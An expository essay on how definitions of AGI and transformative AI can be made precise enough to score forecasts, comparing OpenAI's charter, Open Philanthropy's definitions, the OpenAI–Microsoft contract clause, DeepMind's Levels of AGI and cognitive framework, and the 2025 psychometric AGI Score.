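# Defining AGI so that forecasts about it can be checked

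## What a forecast needs from a definition, and transformative AI as a definition by effects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to describe machines that could rival the human brain and take over industrial and military work that otherwise needs human intelligence. The phrase caught on after the computer scientist Shane Legg suggested it in the early 2000s to Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book of essays on general-purpose AI.

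Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are hard to check because people mean different things by the term. If someone forecasts that AGI will exist by the end of 2030, two careful judges could look at the same systems, test results and economic statistics and disagree about whether the forecast came true, without either making a mistake. Scoring the forecast requires resolution criteria, which are written conditions that determine whether and when it has come true. For AGI, those conditions have to specify five things: the tasks that count, the comparison group (the people the system competes against), the threshold the system has to reach, the evidence that can show it has done so, and the judge who decides.

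### Taking one definition apart

OpenAI's April 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract depending on AGI needs "something a little more concrete". The definition's five parts show where its wording is not specific enough.

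| Part | What it has to fix | What the charter wording supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which activities count, and as of what date | "Economically valuable work": no list, no date, no ruling on physical work |
| Comparison group | Whose performance the system has to beat | "Humans" |
| Threshold | By how much, and on what share of the tasks | "Outperform", at "most" |
| Evidence | Test scores, trials on the job, labor statistics | Nothing |
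| Judge | Who weighs the evidence and decides | Nobody |

Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" work can depend on how the work is measured. In a hypothetical economy of a hundred workers, sixty hold physical jobs that pay one unit each, and forty hold desk jobs that pay two. A new system does every desk job better than the people in it and none of the physical ones. The system outperforms humans at 40 percent of the work if a judge counts workers, but at 57 percent (80 units out of 140) if the judge counts wages, so it meets the definition only by the second measure.

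The missing date becomes a problem over time. Once machines do a job cheaply, people leave it and its pay falls, so the work that remains economically valuable is increasingly the work machines cannot do. If the list of tasks changes with the labor market, AI could automate half the jobs of 2018 and still not meet the definition in 2030. The word "humans" is just as vague. A translation system might outperform nearly every bilingual person but not the best literary translators, and the charter does not specify which group it has to outperform.

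A definition can be based on capability or on effects. A capability definition goes by what a system can do when tested, whether or not anybody uses it. An effect definition goes by what AI changes in the world, such as economic growth. *Transformative AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, treats AGI and superintelligence as defined by capability and transformative AI as defined by effects. The charter wording doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because "outperform" suggests a test, while "economically valuable" could lead a judge to look at payrolls. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework uses a capability definition, since it counts a system's potential and ignores its deployment.

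### Karnofsky's two definitions

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first defined it roughly, as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that left a good deal to judgment, he added a more detailed version. AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

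- AI systems can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that people come to credit widely as the main driver of such a transition. Human scientists may in fact work alongside the systems; the ability to do without them is enough.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or for over half of total world wages, or both.
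- A technology that is itself centered on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Only the description of surveillance and weapons depends wholly on effects. The jobs condition defines a capability, without mentioning a transition, and is the easiest to check. It fixes the task list as of 2016, sets the share at half and adds a cost limit. It also resolves the hundred-worker puzzle, because passing on either count is enough. But it does not specify how well the work has to be done, what would demonstrate the capability or who decides. The science condition combines an ability with a judgment that historians would have to make later.

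Karnofsky called the detailed version "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. He meant it to help readers imagine how they might judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived. This is a lower standard than a forecasting question needs, because one judge can meet it by being consistent, even if other judges disagree. Yet he also used the definition to make a forecast, giving transformative AI a probability of at least 10 percent within 20 years, by 2036.

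Karnofsky's reasons for preferring effects to human-likeness came from grantmaking. A grantmaker asks how many people a development would affect, and how deeply. The answer does not depend on whether a machine has human-like consciousness or emotions, and it does not necessarily depend on how broad the machine's abilities are. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it was poor at most of what people do. He wanted a term that included such a system. He thought its risks and benefits could differ from those of a superintelligence, and he expected many ways to reach transformative AI without copying most functions of the human brain.

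### How large is "comparable to the industrial revolution"?

Three years later his colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant a far smaller change than intended. He partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the later "industrial revolutions" included in the popular count.

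The chart corrects the order of magnitude but doesn't set a threshold. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four published definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One author wrote of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and another placed transformative AI anywhere between a narrow task and superintelligence. They argued that even the definitions that name the industrial revolution leave it unclear what change would be "comparable" to it. Businesses and governments also use "transform" for things AI is already doing.

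Their remedy was to split the concept into grades. Every grade requires practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. The grades then differ in how broad the change is and how extreme:

| Grade | Change required | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and their effect on war |
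| Transformative AI | Broad enough to reach most important aspects of life; a general rise in productivity is one key indicator | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Also extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends once thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

This scale distinguishes the claim of a business consultant who expects AI to matter as much as electricity from that of a grantmaker who expects another industrial revolution. It also introduces a small ambiguity. What Karnofsky called transformative AI is "radically transformative" on this scale, so a forecast of "transformative AI by 2036" could now mean either his standard or a far less demanding one. The boundary that matters most for his forecast also still lacks a numerical threshold. "Radical changes" to measures of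 progress is a better description than "comparable to the industrial revolution", but two judges could still disagree about whether the same chart shows such changes.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI numerically in her 2020 report on forecasting it. She estimated that the growth of world output rose from about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to about 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, transformative AI is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. From a starting point of 2 to 3 percent a year, that means growth of 20 to 30 percent a year.

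Doubling times make the size of the claim easier to see. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3 percent and about 2.6 years at 30 percent. At 20 percent, the lower end of Cotra's range, output doubles in 3.8 years, so she could also express the standard as a world economy that more than doubles within four years. She called this very extreme and noted that most economists considered even 6 percent a year implausible in this century.

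The International Monetary Fund's October 2025 outlook put world growth at 3.2 percent for that year. Ten times that is 32 percent, which is outside Cotra's range. The World Bank weights countries by market exchange rates, while the Fund weights them by purchasing power, and the Bank's figure is usually lower. If growth one day reached 25 percent, a judge would count the threshold as met from a baseline of 2 percent but not from one of 3 percent. A usable question would have to name the data series, the baseline and the number of years the growth has to last, so that a single rebound after a slump would not count. These details are easy to write down, but Karnofsky's later definition, on his blog Cold Takes, was less specific. It described transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future".

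### Three hard cases

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can do nearly every job but withholds it, out of caution or because a government forbids its release. The system would not meet Karnofsky's rough definition, because it has not brought about a transition. It would meet his jobs condition as soon as it could do the work. In principle, it would also qualify under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's grades, which are based on the potential for change. Cotra's version may count the system too, because of her assumption about profitable use, but her number would then lose much of its appeal because a judge would have no growth figures to look up. The judge would have to estimate what the system would have done to the world economy, and economists disagree widely about that. Some think automating labor could lead to explosive growth, while most, on Cotra's account, would not believe in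 6 percent.

If growth does reach 30 percent in a decade that also brings very cheap energy and a wave of new trade, the growth figures will not show how much AI and each of the others contributed. Definitions that use "precipitates", "causes" or "most significant driver" cannot be checked without knowing that. History is a poor guide, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single technology, including the steam engine, had produced change on this scale alone. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps together with other social factors. AI may itself be such a cluster, which makes it less clear what should get the credit.

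The rough definition is hard to apply even to the recent past. World output grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840. On the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates, it more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, and it has grown severalfold since, with software as one of many contributors. A judge who looked at the size of the expansion, and was generous about causes, could argue that transformative AI arrived with the office computer, though hardly anyone would say it did.

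Muehlhauser raised the remaining difficulty in a footnote. Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that developments in AI would more or less "lock in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution within the next few decades, but did not necessarily expect to see the impact itself by then. Similarly, the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. The faster growth that Cotra describes came after 1850. A judge asked in 1810 whether the transition had happened could have answered no and looked wrong to later historians, or answered yes based on an argument that other judges were free to reject. Such delays are normal for technologies with many uses, which, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note, often raise productivity only after much further invention. A forecast for 2036 could therefore fall due decades before there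 is enough evidence to judge it.

Defenders of effect definitions can reply that planners care about effects. Someone preparing for mass unemployment or a shift in military power wants to know about those effects, and a system's test scores are at best a proxy for them. This seems a good reason to use effects when deciding what to worry about, but it is a weaker reason to use them in forecasting, because planners need warning and we can firmly judge that an effect definition has been met only once the effect has occurred. Smaller changes may not give warning either, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think radical transformation could come without any milder stage before it.

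Growth also measures only part of what planners fear. If AI surveillance made a dictatorship impossible to remove while the world economy grew by 1 percent a year, that might well meet Karnofsky's condition on surveillance and weapons, but it would not meet Cotra's threshold. A forecaster who wants judges to agree can ask a narrower question, such as whether world output on the Fund's series will grow by more than 20 percent in each of two consecutive years before 2040. Almost any two judges would give the same answer, but the question no longer mentions AI.

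### A definition with money attached

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, wrote a definition of AGI into a commercial agreement. Under their 2019 partnership, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) it used almost exactly the wording of OpenAI's charter. A clause worth billions of dollars therefore depended on the phrase "most economically valuable work". The trial did not test that phrase. As closing arguments began, The Information, a technology news outlet, observed that AGI had come up throughout the case but had "eluded direct discussion".

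In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement tied AGI to profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work and also be able to earn the money. Many readers took it as a replacement.

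A dollar threshold is less firm than it looks, because the reported test was the *ability* to generate the profit. A judge would have to predict that from the business plans of a company that did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Profit also depends on prices and competitors, so a very capable model might fail the test during a price war. The figure makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), reporting on the same trial, described planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft aimed for a return of similar size.

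In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology also lasted until AGI. The announcement named no panelists and gave no criteria for them to apply. A panel guarantees a single answer, which is useful in a contract, but it gives outsiders no way to predict or check that answer.

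In their public statements, both companies seemed to doubt that AGI would arrive at a single moment. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that it no longer expected a sudden break and now saw AGI as part of a continuous line of increasingly useful systems, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", as The Decoder recounted. In February 2026 OpenAI still said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

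Two months later the arrangement ended. Under terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, its payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft holds a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the clause was gone. The companies replaced it with calendar dates and a cap on the payments, which they can check without deciding what AGI is.

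## Levels of AGI: ranking systems by performance and breadth

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried a different approach. They kept the term AGI, defined it by capability, and replaced the single finish line with a scale, so that people could discuss how far a system had come without first agreeing on where AGI begins. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. They drew six principles from the review:

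- Go by what a system can do, whatever process produces it.
- Require both generality and performance.
- Count cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help, but do not require physical ones.
- Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
- Test with realistic tasks that people value, even if they are hard to score.
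- Describe a path with stages instead of a single endpoint.

If AGI is defined by capabilities, judges don't have to decide whether a machine understands anything or is conscious, since no agreed test exists for either. Such a definition also leaves out conditions that may turn out to be irrelevant. Gubrud's 1997 definition required machines to rival the brain in complexity, but language models became useful without learning the way people do.

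Judging a system by what it can do, rather than by whether it is deployed, matters because laws, ethical concerns and public opinion can keep a capable system out of use. On this view, a laboratory that withholds a system able to do nearly every job has still built AGI, although outsiders can confirm this only if the laboratory lets them test it.

Morris and colleagues compare their levels of AGI to the levels of driving automation, which gave regulators and carmakers a shared vocabulary. Rival definitions of AGI fit different levels: the claim that 2023 chatbots were AGI fits the lowest AGI level, while OpenAI's charter definition fits one near the top. People who disagree about whether AGI exists may have different levels in mind, and a forecasting question can avoid this confusion by specifying a level.

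### The grid

The framework rates systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks they do that well). A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples date from the original paper.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
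|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
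| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

Level 4 was named "Virtuoso" in the original version. A general system reaches a level by achieving the required performance on *most* cognitive (non-physical) tasks, though "most" is not given a number. The system may perform much better on some of these tasks.

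"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing would compare the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This partly answers an objection in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), which holds that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. A percentile within a named group is much more definite than "humans", but someone still has to decide who has the skill. Suppose 200 adults can write a simple program, and the best 20 of them program for a living. A system has to beat 100 of the 200 to reach the midpoint of everyone who can program, but 190 to reach the midpoint of the professionals.

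Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, although their rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw. They add that it may only be Competent in practice, since most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. They want benchmarks to approximate this everyday performance, which is hard to reconcile with rating systems by their potential. Two judges could therefore cite the paper for different ratings of DALL-E 2, one Expert and the other Competent.

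### Where the chatbots stood, and where they stand now

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall. The 2025 revision kept this assessment with its original date, so the rating does not cover the models of 2025.

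A later DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), comes close to placing current models on the scale again. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both this report and the Levels paper. The report equates AGI with the Competent level and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to reach it. Mathematics is no longer a good example of weakness, since the report's list of recent AI achievements includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch.

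Genewein and colleagues also describe Competent AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, whereas the original definition compares the system with the median *skilled* adult. Among the 1,000 adults above, the median person cannot program at all, so any system that writes a working program would pass on that task. Genewein and colleagues use the term informally and don't need a sharp line, but a forecaster who wrote "Competent AGI" into a question would have to say which version applies. Their clarification that the comparison is with today's people is worth borrowing, because future people with better tools would be harder to match.

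### A system that passes 80 tasks out of 100

Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 80 of a benchmark's 100 cognitive tasks but cannot learn new skills. Is it Competent AGI?

Judges could disagree about whether a system that performs at a given level on most tasks is general at that level. One could say yes, because Morris and colleagues write that a system passing the majority of a suitable benchmark can, for practical purposes, count as general at that level. Another could say no, because the paper also expects the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100, and gives 90 percent as an example of a possible rule. A third could fail any system that can't learn new skills, whatever its total score, because the paper describes that ability as essential to generality. Yet the paper also leaves open whether any tasks should be compulsory,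 and gives metacognitive tasks as its example.

The total depends on who chose the tasks. Suppose the system fails all 20 tasks in spatial reasoning, social understanding and learning, and passes the rest. If another team gave those areas half of the benchmark instead of a fifth, the system would pass only 50 of 100 tasks, which is not a majority.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rates the definition "Not Feasible", arguing that a definition focused on direct performance over adaptation requires a system nobody could build with finite resources. This would be a strong objection to a definition that demanded every task, but Morris and colleagues ask only for most tasks. They want the benchmark to include learning for a similar reason, since nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. The criticism still gives them a reason to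 make learning a requirement.

### A benchmark that keeps changing

Morris and colleagues deliberately left open which tasks to use and what share of them a system must pass. They thought choosing the tasks was too complex for one team and should involve other organizations and disciplines. They were reluctant to set a share because people also perform inconsistently across tasks yet are generally intelligent, and because broad but imperfect ability could already have a large impact. They also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, though they suggest that a self-driving car should probably be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids.

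"Levels of AGI" also concludes that nobody can list everything a general system might do, so it proposes a "living benchmark" with a procedure for inventing and agreeing on new tasks. Testers could keep probing for weaknesses until the remaining failures were too unusual to matter. This is a sensible way to study a system, and a changing set of tasks is harder for a company to train its model to pass than a known list.

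It is less suitable for a forecast with a deadline. Suppose the forecast is that some system will pass 90 percent of the benchmark by the end of 2030. In 2028 a system passes 92 tasks out of 100. The testers then add 30 harder tasks, and the system passes 12 of them, for a total of 104 out of 130, or 80 percent. A judge would rule that the forecast came true using the 2028 version of the benchmark, but not using the 2030 version. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more generally that performance-based definitions let people enlarge or narrow the set of tasks after the fact, and that whoever claims to have built AGI usually gets to choose the tasks.

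It may be better to freeze the procedure for creating the benchmark than the benchmark itself. Freezing the tasks on the day the question opens would settle what is tested, but they might leak into training data by 2030. The question could instead specify the areas to test, the number of tasks from each and the share a system must pass, and an independent group could write new tasks shortly before the deadline. Forecasters would then know what kind of test to expect without knowing the exact tasks.

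### Ten faculties and a human sample

DeepMind supplied some of the missing parts in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose group includes Morris, Dafoe and Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception, taking in information from the senses or from text
- generation, producing text, speech or actions
- attention, focusing on what matters
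- learning, acquiring new knowledge and skills
- memory, storing and retrieving information
- reasoning, drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition, knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habitual responses

Two of the ten domains in Burnell and colleagues' framework, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and co-authors, also has ten domains, but Burnell and colleagues argue that existing efforts miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

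The evaluation has three stages. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty, which produces a cognitive profile with ten separate results. The tasks should be private, so that the system has not seen them in training, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results.

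| Part of the definition | Levels of AGI | 2026 cognitive framework |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Most non-physical tasks, with no list | Ten faculties, with the abilities in each; many tests still missing |
| Comparison group | Adults who have the relevant skill | A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| Threshold | A percentile for each level, but no pass share | A percentile on each faculty, but no line for AGI |
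| Evidence | A living benchmark that does not exist yet | Private tests, with the same conditions for people and systems |
| Judge | Unnamed testers | An unnamed independent auditor |

The imaginary system that cannot learn would have a clear weakness in this framework. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, however strong it is elsewhere. They do not say what would count as AGI. They say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, but that even one at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny.

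The scoring within each faculty is also unsettled. Learning, for example, covers six abilities, including forming concepts, learning from consequences and learning by watching others. A system that learns quickly during a conversation but forgets afterwards might score above the median if testers average the results, and below it if they require the learning to last. Burnell and colleagues mention both simple totals and sophisticated statistical models without choosing between them.

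The new comparison group is easier to recruit than a separate group of skilled adults for every task, but it sets a lower standard for specialist work. Most people with a secondary education know little law, so a system could beat the sample's median on legal knowledge and score well below the median lawyer. A system with a good profile under the 2026 framework therefore may not have reached the Competent level of the older one.

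Many of the tests also did not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and the profiles they published describe hypothetical systems. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a public competition to build the missing evaluations.

### Legg's "minimal AGI"

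Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sees a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He defines this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* reports that he first gave even odds for 2028 in 2009.

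Minimal AGI resembles the Competent level, where Morris and colleagues placed Legg's 2008 definition, but a system could meet either standard without meeting the other. Legg compares systems with typical people, who are easier to match than the skilled people used for the Competent level. But he wants a system to pass *all* the typical tasks in a comprehensive test suite, whereas a Competent system needs to pass only most.

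After a system passed the suite, his test would give teams of people full access to its inner workings and months to search for weak points. The system would qualify only if they found none. This makes it harder for a company to win by choosing convenient tasks. But a system finished in November 2028 could not complete the test that year, so a forecasting question based on the test has to say whether the system or the verdict must exist by the deadline. It also has to say how serious a failure must be to count.

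The wording has also changed. Legg described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *No Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims that AGI is near, called this a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what the two had publicly discussed a year earlier. If he is right, Legg's unchanged odds of 50 percent are less impressive than they look, because they may now refer to an easier target.

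Legg repeated the forecast in September 2026, after OpenAI's president had welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He called such announcements premature and kept his odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The same article reports that DeepMind defines AGI as a system with *all* the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which sounds much more like Legg's full AGI than his minimal AGI.

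That month Legg and two colleagues opened the DeepMind Institute with an essay that begins "As we near AGI". *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*, a French report on the launch, says the directors think the technology still lacks consistency and creativity. Repeated trials can measure consistency, but creativity is harder to measure. Burnell and colleagues left it out of their ten faculties partly because judges disagree about the quality of original work.

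## The 2025 "Definition of AGI": scoring AI on tests of human cognition

Five months before DeepMind published its ten faculties, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) set out a test based on a similar list and used it to score two AI models. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of the adult's abilities. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence the test is based on.

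Hendrycks and colleagues turn their definition into an AGI Score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent means AGI. The score leaves out physical skills and is not meant to predict automation. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for an AI that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people.

### Where the ten domains come from

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers had mostly argued about "general intelligence" without using the research on human test scores, even though psychologists already had a definition of it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which is named after three psychologists and based on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated measurements.

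Suppose several hundred people take tests of vocabulary, puzzles and arithmetic, and those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The simplest model treats each score as a general ability, *g*, multiplied by a "loading" for that test, plus a part specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If the three correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce them exactly (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and so on). If a second vocabulary test also has a loading of 0.8, the model predicts a correlation of 0.64 between the two vocabulary tests. If the real figure is 0.85, they must share something besides *g*, such as verbal knowledge.

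Psychologists repeated this kind of analysis on many collections of tests and arrived at a hierarchy of abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes it, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. McGrew's 2009 version lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the bodily abilities and arrange the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each.

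### How a system earns its points

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, reading other minds, planning, adapting | 0 | 7 |
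| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
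| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. In a reasoning task, a shopper picks up a can of chips that has gone moldy inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mold. In a memory task, the system reads a new 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In a speed task, the system closes all the tabs in a browser window with a virtual mouse.

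Each ability within a domain is worth between one and six points, and many have explicit pass marks. Full marks in science require the top grade on Advanced Placement exams (college-level exams for American high-school students) in two of physics, chemistry and biology. That grade often puts a student in about the top fifth of test-takers. Full marks for finding rules in visual puzzles require the 90th percentile, while the speed tests require only the average of well-educated adults, so the comparison group changes from task to task. Probably few college graduates would score 100 percent, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, not just someone with a degree.

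The phrase "well-educated adult" can sound much less demanding than this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on *many* cognitive tasks. Its author concluded from evidence from 2024 and 2025 that the psychometric definition did not support that claim.

Pass marks also hide some progress. A system earns four of the retrieval points, with no partial credit, only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual quiz, without searching the internet. GPT-5's rate was over 30 percent, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). A successor that cut the rate to 6 percent would still earn none of the four points.

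GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, a paper from November 2026, still took its frontier-model scores from the 2025 table. Results on single benchmarks can't replace the missing scores for newer models. For instance, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studies how two newer models fail at a set of interactive games, but Hendrycks and colleagues relate that challenge to "adaptation", which is worth one point out of 100.

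### How much the weights matter

The total counts all ten domains equally, but nobody knows whether they are equally important. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would have 57 points out of 110, or 52 percent. Without speed, it would have 54 out of 90, or 60 percent. The number of domains is also a choice, since McGrew's 2009 list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If the two were merged into one 10-point domain and GPT-5 got the average of its scores, 0 and 4, it would have 55 out of 90, or 61 percent.

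Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights to stay agnostic about which abilities matter most. In people, reasoning tests strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests, but that may not hold for AI, so the group saw no basis for giving reasoning more weight. They accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total.

This is a fair reply, and the definition itself has a stronger defense. A system with full marks in every domain scores 100 percent under any weights, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree on whether a system has reached AGI. They will disagree about how far a system is from AGI and about any cut-off below 100 percent. A system at 95 percent whose five missing points were all in memory storage would drop to 91 percent if storage counted double.

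### Making weak domains count for more

A different complaint is that an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues raise it themselves: a system could score 90 percent with nothing at all for memory storage, and this "amnesia" would severely limit it. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means. For ten domain scores s₁ to s₁₀, each rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the formula is:

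AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

The exponent *p* controls how far a strong domain can compensate for a weak one. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. For a system with just two domains, at 90 and 10, these come to 50, 30 and 18. Fourati does not pick one exponent but averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

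AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent. Fourati started from GPT-5's score of 58 percent in the first version of the definition paper. Hendrycks and colleagues later changed that score to 57 percent.

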